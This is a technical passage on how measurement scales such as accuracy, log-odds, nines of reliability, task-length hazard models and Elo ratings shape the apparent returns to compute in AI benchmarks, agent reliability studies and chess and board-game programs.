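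Mistakes in the answer key also distort the apparent returns to compute. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of a test's questions, and two successive models score 90% and 93% without matching any of the wrong answers. The apparent error rate falls by 30%, from 10% to 7%. On the correctly keyed questions, the models score 94.7% and 97.9%, so their real error rate falls by 60%. A curve can therefore flatten because few usable questions are left to get right, even if the models are improving as fast as before. This is one reason to plot errors on a logarithmic scale instead, after removing the faulty questions.

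Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. They then usually replace it. SuperGLUE succeeded GLUE, an earlier collection of language tasks. Zhang and colleagues list MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts, among the more recent attempts to restore room for improvement. Saturation can also depend on model size. By the end of Zhang and colleagues' data, 13-billion-parameter models were close to the top on MATH, while larger models still had a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro.

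A replacement test is useful only if current models fail much of it, so they start near the bottom of a new S-curve. The same models can then appear to stagnate on the old test while improving quickly on the new one. A chart that follows whichever benchmark is currently popular will tend to show rapid gains, because researchers drop each test as its curve flattens. A percentage point on one test is not equivalent to a percentage point on the other, and putting both on one scale requires a statistical model like those used to build capability indices.

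Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data. Zhang's group checked for this on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. They compared models released before and after the contest, adjusting for each model's score on an older mathematics test. Among 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than expected. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), though modest leakage remains possible.

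### The straight lines on the o1 chart

One of the most widely discussed charts of accuracy against compute also uses AIME problems. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, plots o1's accuracy on these problems in two panels, one against training compute and the other against the compute o1 used while answering. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and accuracy rises in roughly a straight line in both panels.

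Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought, says that many people have become excited about such results because they misread them. A straight line on these axes means logarithmic returns. Ord's *Scaling Paradox*, also for Forethought, makes the equivalent point that steady gains in accuracy need exponentially more compute. In computer science, that is typical of brute force and normally a sign that a problem is intractable for the method in use.

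Ord is right about accuracy, but the chart doesn't establish that mathematical *ability* has logarithmic returns. In the table at the start of this section, accuracy on 20-token answers rises from 14% to 37% to 61% over two successive 90-fold increases in compute. On a log axis these points lie almost exactly on a straight line, yet the underlying loss follows a power law. The middle of most S-curves looks straight, so a straight line there is little evidence of how the underlying measure scales. The line also can't continue for long, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

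*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a similar line, with a fixed gain in first-attempt accuracy for each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. It deliberately keeps to that middle stretch by fitting only problems of intermediate difficulty, where the models aren't near the ceiling. The accuracy the models reached with a given amount of this compute depended strongly on their pre-training loss, so log-loss is still useful for predicting accuracy after training that doesn't aim to reduce it.

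The two kinds of compute on the o1 chart also bring very different returns. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Developers could make such large increases at first because they were using very little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. If it already uses half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, so the same gain in accuracy requires a much larger increase in total training compute.

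## Error rates, nines of reliability and the length of tasks

Raising a model's accuracy from 90% to 99% adds 9 percentage points, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9, but each step removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. Engineers often count reliability in nines for this reason. An error rate of *ε* corresponds to −log₁₀ *ε* nines, so 90% accuracy is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three and 50% is about 0.3.

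### What a nine costs in compute

Suppose the error rate falls as a power of compute, so that *ε* = *kC*^(−*a*), where *C* is compute and *k* and *a* are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

nines = *a* log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *k*

The number of nines then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and every tenfold increase in compute adds *a* nines. Accuracy flattens over the same range because each nine adds a tenth as many percentage points as the one before.

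The accuracy formula given earlier offers some reason to expect such a power law. Fogelson and colleagues show that when errors are rare, the formula makes their rate proportional to the reducible loss, so it falls with compute at the same exponent. With the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann's formula, each additional nine takes about 3 million times as much compute. Returns can therefore be steady when measured in nines and still be very poor, although real error rates, like real accuracy scores, may improve much faster than the formula implies.

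The line also stays straight only if the error rate has no floor. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model can't score above 99%, or two nines. The number of questions sets another limit. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake, so even a perfect score on a 300-question test is weak evidence of more than two nines.

### Accuracy, log-odds and nines on the same models

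A third scale, log-odds, treats success and failure symmetrically. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 10, a success rate of 99% has log-odds of 2.0, 50% has 0 and 1% has −2.0.

The table extends the earlier example, in which models give 20-token answers and their loss falls as a power of compute. Each row uses 8,100 times the compute of the row above.

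| Compute | Accuracy | Log-odds | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | −3.47 | 0.00 |
| 8,100 | 14% | −0.81 | 0.06 |
| 66 million | 61% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 530 billion | 88% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 4 quadrillion | 97% | 1.50 | 1.51 |

Gains in accuracy grow and then shrink. Gains in log-odds shrink from 2.7 to 0.6 per row, so progress seems to slow from the start, while gains in nines grow from 0.06 to 0.58 per row, so progress seems to accelerate. Both settle at about 0.6 per row once errors are rare, because the odds of success are then almost exactly one over the error rate.

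The choice of scale should depend on what happens after a success or a failure. Plain accuracy fits if every success is worth the same and every failure does little harm, as when a programmer reads each suggestion and deletes the bad ones. A gain of 5 percentage points is then worth the same anywhere on the scale.

When answers are easy to check and failed attempts can be retried, improvements at low success rates matter more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents (models that act through software tools), discusses this in a note on capability metrics, using a formula from earlier work. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of a correct answer is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% therefore cuts the cost by 90%, while raising it from 90% to 99% cuts it by 9%.

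Where retries work, they also add nines with much less compute than training does. With a perfect checker and independent attempts, a model that fails 10% of the time fails three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. Allowing up to three attempts therefore gives three nines of reliability for an average of 1.11 attempts per task, while each extra nine from training takes a several-million-fold increase in compute on the estimate above. The gain is smaller if the checker makes mistakes or the attempts aren't independent, and a model that fails because it lacks some skill will probably fail again.

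Log-odds are useful when even a rare success matters. METR notes that OpenAI reported the probability of solving the Erdős unit-distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, at different amounts of inference compute. Only one correct proof is needed, and raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% cuts the expected number of attempts by a factor of ten. Base-10 log-odds then rise by about one unit, while accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points and nines hardly change.

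When failures are serious, the error rate or the number of nines is the more useful metric. METR notes that in some cases going from 95% to 100% reliability is far more valuable than going from 40% to 45%. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports injury crashes per million miles and compares them with the rate for human drivers. If human drivers had four such crashes per million miles and driverless cars had one, the share of miles without an injury crash would be 99.9996% for humans and 99.9999% for driverless cars. That difference is too small to see on an accuracy chart, but over 100 million miles it means 100 injury crashes instead of 400.

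Even here, the apparent returns depend on whether they are measured by error rate or in nines. Another cut by three quarters would add the same 0.6 nines as the first but prevent only 75 crashes over the same distance. If the mileage is fixed and each crash does equal harm, each additional nine brings a smaller benefit. Nines are the better scale if people use the system more as it gets safer, since at a quarter of the crash rate they can travel four times as far with the same total harm.

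Reliability in nines must also be stated per unit of exposure, such as an hour or a flight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That is nine nines per hour but eight per ten-hour flight. For the same overall reliability, each part of a longer task has to be more reliable.

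### From errors per step to the length of a task

Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, the model fails each one with probability *ε*, the failures are independent, and any failure ruins the task. The model then completes the task with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *q* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln *q* ÷ ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ −ln *q* ÷ *ε*

The approximation holds for small *ε*, where ln(1 − *ε*) is close to −*ε*.

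| Error per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 69 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 105 | 10 |

Each extra nine of per-step reliability makes the feasible task about ten times as long. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lengthens the task that the model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. Requiring 99% success on the whole task instead of 50% shortens the feasible task by a factor of 69.

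*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short-task benchmarks make progress look slower than it is. For the 50% length to keep doubling, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gain in accuracy shrinks by almost half with each doubling. The paper suggests that if economic value depends on task length, spending more on compute may be worthwhile even though short-task benchmarks show diminishing returns.

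An earlier post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, made the same argument but said that success on a long task improves exponentially. A commenter pointed out that for a fixed number of steps *k*, success is *x*^*k*, a polynomial in the per-step accuracy *x*. The longest task the model can complete at a fixed success rate does grow faster than linearly in *x*.

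Feasible task length grows differently with compute than with accuracy. If *ε* falls as *C*^(−*a*), the feasible length rises as *C*^*a*. At an exponent of 0.154, returns to compute are still strongly diminishing. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute would lengthen tasks by 28% a year, far less than the growth METR has measured. Compounding explains why small gains in accuracy may be worth a lot, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to achieve them.

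The formula also requires a definition of a step. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, distinguish the number of operations in a computer task from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. They estimated depth by telling two models how many turns they had and finding the smallest limit at which either succeeded. Of the automatically generated tasks that the models solved, 94% needed no more than three turns. An agent can write a hundred independent commands into one script, so the number of commands may be a poor measure of how many chances it has to go wrong.

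### Does accuracy per step stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering.

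All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, so a one-step test would have shown almost no difference between most of them. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains from size didn't appear to diminish, though each family had at most four sizes, too few for Sinha and colleagues to fit a scaling law.

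Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that was wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. But models also made more errors when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less affected. This may happen because a model trained to continue text plausibly treats its own mistakes as part of the pattern to continue.

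Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

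If errors were independent, those last two results would correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.95% and 99.99%, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length. The task is artificial, and its scoring gives no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake, as agents often can in real work. But the results are good evidence that models can differ greatly in reliability after their short-task scores become indistinguishable.

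### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with the time a skilled human needs, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each human minute of the task. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before failing, this chance is the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives the exponential curve of radioactive decay:

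success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also gives the length of task an agent can do at other levels of reliability. The 80% length is about a third of the half-life, the 90% length a seventh, the 99% length a seventieth and the 99.9% length a seven-hundredth. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had then measured, agents would reach each further nine of reliability on tasks of a given length about two years after the last.

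Ord tested this against METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% length of 59 minutes and an 80% length of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% length of 19 minutes, and the difference is within the noise. Comparing the curves by eye, without a formal test, Ord found that the exponential fitted six agents about as well as METR's S-curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared similar curves on a collection of mathematical programming problems and found that they gave similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

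A constant hazard rate didn't fit the human data as well. Humans succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so it would predict a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours. Their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. The human data also pooled people of different ability, and a mixture of exponential curves falls more slowly at long durations than a single exponential with the same half-life.

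*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's essay, assumes instead that a model tends to fail a long task on its hardest part. It represents each task and each model by a set of random numbers, with larger sets for longer tasks and better models. The model succeeds if its set contains the highest number. If the model's set has *m* numbers and the task's has *t*, the chance of success is *m*/(*m* + *t*), so the odds are *m*/*t*. Doubling a task's length halves the odds, which would make log-odds the natural scale for success.

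This predicts a slope of 1 when log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of task length. METR's data gave slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models and 0.56 for humans. The post's author thought both accounts were incomplete, because Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors and the alternative leaves out failures on parts easier than the hardest one. Ord replied that a sequence of subtasks with different difficulties would be more realistic than either.

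In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which replaces *t*/*h* in the formula with (*t*/*h*)^*k*. The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls during the task if *k* is below 1. The fitted *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table compares the three curves for an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks.

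| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99.3% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

The curves are hard to tell apart near the middle, where most of the information is, but at 36 seconds they imply error rates of 0.7%, 4.3% and 1.0%, a sixfold range. In an example Ord gives, the 99% length is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's S-curve, though both fit the data about equally well. A measured 50% length is therefore a poor guide to how long a task an agent can do with 99% or 99.9% reliability.

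### Impossible tasks and correlated failures

A falling hazard rate could mean that agents get safer as they proceed, perhaps because they catch their errors or because the difficult decisions come early. It could also result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on each task, but a much higher one on some tasks than on others. It soon fails the hard tasks, so the tasks still in progress are mostly easy ones, and the average hazard rate falls even though the rate for each task stays constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

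Repeated runs show that tasks do differ this much. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. A retry would help with the 42% it solved only some of the time, but ten attempts weren't enough for the other 22%.

In a larger test, reported in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A simulated customer supplied details when asked, and software then checked the records for missing, wrong or unwanted changes.

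| Model | Success on one run | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

With the same 66.5% chance of success on every task and independent runs, Claude Opus 5 would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of tasks. Its failures must be heavily concentrated in particular tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states the general rule that any variation shared between runs of a task makes a streak of successes more likely than the average success rate implies, and proposes using the excess of streaks to detect correlation between runs.

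Correlated failures help someone who needs the same task done repeatedly and can find out which tasks are safe, but they hurt someone relying on retries. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 is 9 points for success on a single run and 30 for success on all 20, so the gap between two models also depends on how many successes in a row the work needs. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, which would be impressive if a reliable checker could pick out the successes. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after making valid changes, so spotting a failure may take nearly as much work as doing the task.

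### What repeated runs reveal about the hazard rate

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no amount of single-run data can rule out a hazard that rises within each task, if the data follow a Weibull curve or METR's S-curve and task difficulty may vary freely. Repeated runs can help. If each task has its own constant hazard, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without failure. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at both lengths. If two successes on the one-hour task are more likely than one on the two-hour task, the hazard is rising with length.

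In the main analyses of METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no statistically clear case of a falling hazard. For leading models, the data suggested a rising hazard in all five models from an older release and nine of ten from a newer one. But this result disappeared for all ten newer models when Zhao used only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts rather than estimates.

All such comparisons also assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The same 24 steps appeared either as a complete task or as the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when more steps followed. By the step formula, the average error per step rose from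 0.6% to 1.4%.

A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. The experiment covers two fairly small models and one artificial task, but it is direct evidence against treating *ε* as a fixed property of a model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) studied agents making a long series of decisions and also found that the hazard accelerates. It advises operators to plan for shorter tasks than the simple formula allows.

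Ord's first model is probably wrong in detail, and nobody has yet established whether the hazard rate rises or falls during realistic tasks. The half-life is still a reasonable rule of thumb near the task length at which the success rate is 50%, but it is a weak basis for estimates at 99%.

### Is reliability improving?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. Their overall reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months, the score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

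This is a real weakness in the agents, but it doesn't show that error rates have stopped falling. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures to be independent of accuracy. For a task with success rate *p*, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task scores 0.64 before and after, though it has gained almost a whole nine of reliability. If it improves only to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to zero.

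An average score can hide failures that matter. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had eight models collect trade records from a simulated service that sometimes returned faults or duplicates. GPT-4o ranked fifth on average but scored zero in its worst case. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never fell below 0.787 out of 1. For a user who can't tolerate one ruined dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5 may well be the better model, whatever its average.

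The same experiment shows that an agent's reliability may not all come from the model. In the benchmark's original version, the surrounding software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and the scoring checked the form of the records but not whether they were correct. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Differences appeared only after the researchers gave those tasks to the models and compared the records with the correct ones. Better software around a model can add nines without more training compute, so some of the improvement in a chart of an agent's error rate against training compute may come from that software.

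## Elo ratings: linear or exponential by choice of unit

Games such as chess have no answer key, so researchers infer a program's strength from its results against opponents. The usual scale is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for human chess players. If players A and B have ratings *r*_A and *r*_B, the expected score of A is

*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*r*_B − *r*_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated 1,800 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, against one rated 1,600. The expected score is the same for 3,800 against 3,600, because the formula depends only on the difference between the ratings.

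The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each player a positive strength *γ* instead, and A's expected score against B is *γ*_A/(*γ*_A + *γ*_B). Fogelson and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each player holds *γ* tickets and one draw picks the winner. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that Elo is the same model on a logarithmic scale, with *r* = 400 log₁₀ *γ*. A 200-point lead is a strength ratio of 3.16, which again gives an expected score of 3.16/4.16 = 0.76. If a rating rises by *c* points for every tenfold increase in compute, strength is proportional to compute raised to the power *c*/400, so logarithmic returns in Elo are power-law returns in strength.

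### Computing power in five fields

Thompson and colleagues found five fields in which performance rose linearly as computing power grew exponentially. For two of them, chess and Go, they measured performance in Elo ratings. Their chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019, with computing power measured in positions examined per second. Their Go data start in 1990.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Data points | Variance explained |
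|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error lower by 0.30 to 0.36°F | 18 to 22 | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

The last two rows are weak evidence. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing power. For oil, the researchers had meant to study four companies, but two had too few data points and Chevron's success rates jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%, which left only BP. BP's success rate with a given amount of compute fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out, so the researchers had to remove a time trend from its results. Its computing power also grew at a nearly constant rate over the same period,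 so it is very hard to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of time.

Algorithms improved over the same decades, so compute didn't necessarily cause all the variance it explains. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with vastly more computing power. Better algorithms probably account for some of the 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, though Deep Blue's designers had expected about 200 points from faster hardware alone.

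A gain of 242 points multiplies Bradley–Terry strength by 10^(242/400), or about four. The table applies this factor repeatedly.

| Compute | Elo gain | Strength | Expected score against the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 | 99.6% |

All three columns describe the same programs, but with each tenfold increase in compute, the Elo rating rises by a constant amount, strength rises by increasingly large amounts, and the expected score levels off.

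Thompson and colleagues contrasted their linear results with the power law that economic theory assumes. For chess and Go, the contrast comes from measuring performance in Elo. When performance is measured as strength instead, both games follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, well within the range the theory expects. The researchers also fitted a power law to the Elo ratings and got an exponent of only 0.05 for each game, but this means little because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary.

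### Felten's straight line

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten's graph showed the best programs' Elo ratings rising in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten argued that if designing better machines is like chess, exponentially better designers would make only linear progress. Under a simple growth equation, machine intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly. Felten considered this plausible but not certain, and thought it put the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion.

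Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, conceding most of the mathematics. An exponentiated rating, which Felten called ExpElo, predicts results exactly as well as Elo, using ratios instead of differences. Felten therefore asked which scale is the more natural measure of intelligence at chess. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

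The classes can't settle this. Because they are equally wide, a player at the bottom of each class has the same odds against a player at the bottom of the class below. ExpElo preserves this too, as a constant ratio of 3.16 between classes. The federation's choice shows that equal steps in odds are a convenient way to group human players. It may also reflect a feeling among players that the steps are equally large, which would be some evidence about the ordinary notion of chess skill. But Felten's argument requires a measure of how much a machine's ability contributes to designing the next machine, which chess officials had no reason to consider.

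Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs' ratings rose by 37.6 points a year on average, which is 24% a year in strength, while computing power grew by 38% a year. Strength grew exponentially over time but with diminishing returns to compute, so the objection doesn't show that chess programs have had an explosion of their own.

Even that conclusion depends on counting single games. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, a program given twice the compute has odds of about 3 to 2 of winning a game against the original. Ignoring draws, its odds of winning an 11-game match are about 3 to 1. Doubling the compute therefore less than doubles the odds of winning a game, which is a diminishing return, but more than doubles the odds of winning a match, which is an increasing one.

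A commenter, Sami Liedes, argued that intelligences can only be ranked, so any numerical measure of their growth is arbitrary. Felten called this "arguably correct for chess" but said that many other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Liedes's claim is too strong for chess, because game results show how often one player beats another as well as which is better. But Felten's error rate has the same problem as Elo, since it can also be expressed on a logarithmic scale by counting the nines in the accuracy (99.9% is three nines).

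Some progress in chess can be measured without choosing between the linear and exponential scales. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source program, reported that version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The comparison requires only a judgement that the two versions' analyses are about equally good.

### Training compute in board games

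Chess programs such as Deep Blue used their computing power while choosing moves. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the returns to training compute on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that trains a neural network by having it play against itself, aided by a search through possible moves. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training and calculated Elo ratings from about 700 million matches.

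On every board size, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Jones summarised the rise by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The random-number model from the reply to Ord's half-life essay predicts the same result if each player draws as many numbers as it has compute. A two-thirds win rate would mean that strength is proportional to compute, but the fitted slope is somewhat steeper and implies a 70% win rate.

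Neumann and Gros ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. In both games, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and strength grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55.

| Game | Compute measured | Elo points per tenfold increase | Exponent for strength | Expected score with twice the compute |
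|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | training | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Go | during play | 246 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Chess | during play | 242 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | training | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |

Returns in Hex are logarithmic on the Elo scale and increasing on the strength scale, since the exponent is above 1. Neumann and Gros could not explain why the exponent is so much higher in Hex than in their own games, but suggested that the type of game or the network's design might be responsible. The exponent may also depend on training settings, which they mostly left untuned.

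Training compute and the compute used for search during play can substitute for each other. Jones found that ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less search compute at the same rating. A chart of ratings against one kind of compute therefore shows the returns only for a fixed amount of the other.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) tested their networks on positions that a game-solving program had labelled, and found that the networks' loss predicted the scaling of playing strength poorly. In checkers and Oware, an African board game, ratings rose with network size and then fell for the largest networks. Perfect play didn't cause this decline, because Oware agents with other training settings reached higher ratings. In both games, play converges on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often. The larger networks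 evaluated these positions better but did worse on the early positions that matter more.

### Perfect play, draws and the pool of opponents

In any game where imperfect opponents can still take points from a perfect player, perfect play puts a ceiling on ratings, and the height of that ceiling depends on the game. In Hex, each step up in board size added about 500 Elo points to the gap between random and perfect play and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A plot of rating against compute can therefore flatten at 10¹³ operations on one board while still rising steeply on a larger one.

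Felten's post estimates how far a chess program's rating might be below that of a perfect player. It assumes that the program makes a mistake on 1% of its moves, that a game takes 50 moves, and that the program loses whenever it makes a mistake but otherwise scores half a point on average against a perfect player. Felten rounded the share of games without a mistake to a half, which gives an expected score of 25% and a gap of at most about 200 points. Without the rounding, the expected score is 0.99^50 ÷ 2, or 30%.

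| Mistakes per move | Expected score against perfect play | Greatest possible gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 145 |
| 0.1% | 47.6% | 17 |
| 0.01% | 49.8% | 2 |

Each additional nine of reliability per move (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) now adds about a tenth as many Elo points as the one before. Progress measured in nines would look steady even when Elo ratings had almost stopped rising.

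Draws compress ratings in a similar way. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which corresponds to an expected score of 56%. They also report that it wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to 191 points, so the advance looks more than four times as large if only decisive pairs count.

A rating also describes a player relative to a pool of opponents, and Elo assumes that the players in the pool can be ranked in a consistent order. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a case where ratings are entirely uninformative, because each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other. Even in chess, a player's rating depends on the conditions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 in one variant of chess and 3,829 in another.

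### Has chess reached Felten's ceiling?

Felten predicted that computer chess would soon stop improving on either scale. Research by the computer scientist Ken Regan suggested that perfect play had a rating of about 3,600. Felten put Stockfish at about 3,400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500, a rating at which it would score 36% against a perfect player. At the historical pace of 50 points a year, ratings could keep rising for only a couple of years.

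Ratings have since passed that number. Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, led the list of the Swedish testing group SSDF (2022) at 3,591 points, and a year later SSDF (2023) gave a newer version 3,610, the first rating above 3,600 on its list. In May 2026 CCRL (2026), another testing group, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in fast games. But these figures can't refute Regan's estimate, because each group sets its own zero point. The tester Pohl (2026) fixes Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that no realistic human scale exists for programs this strong.

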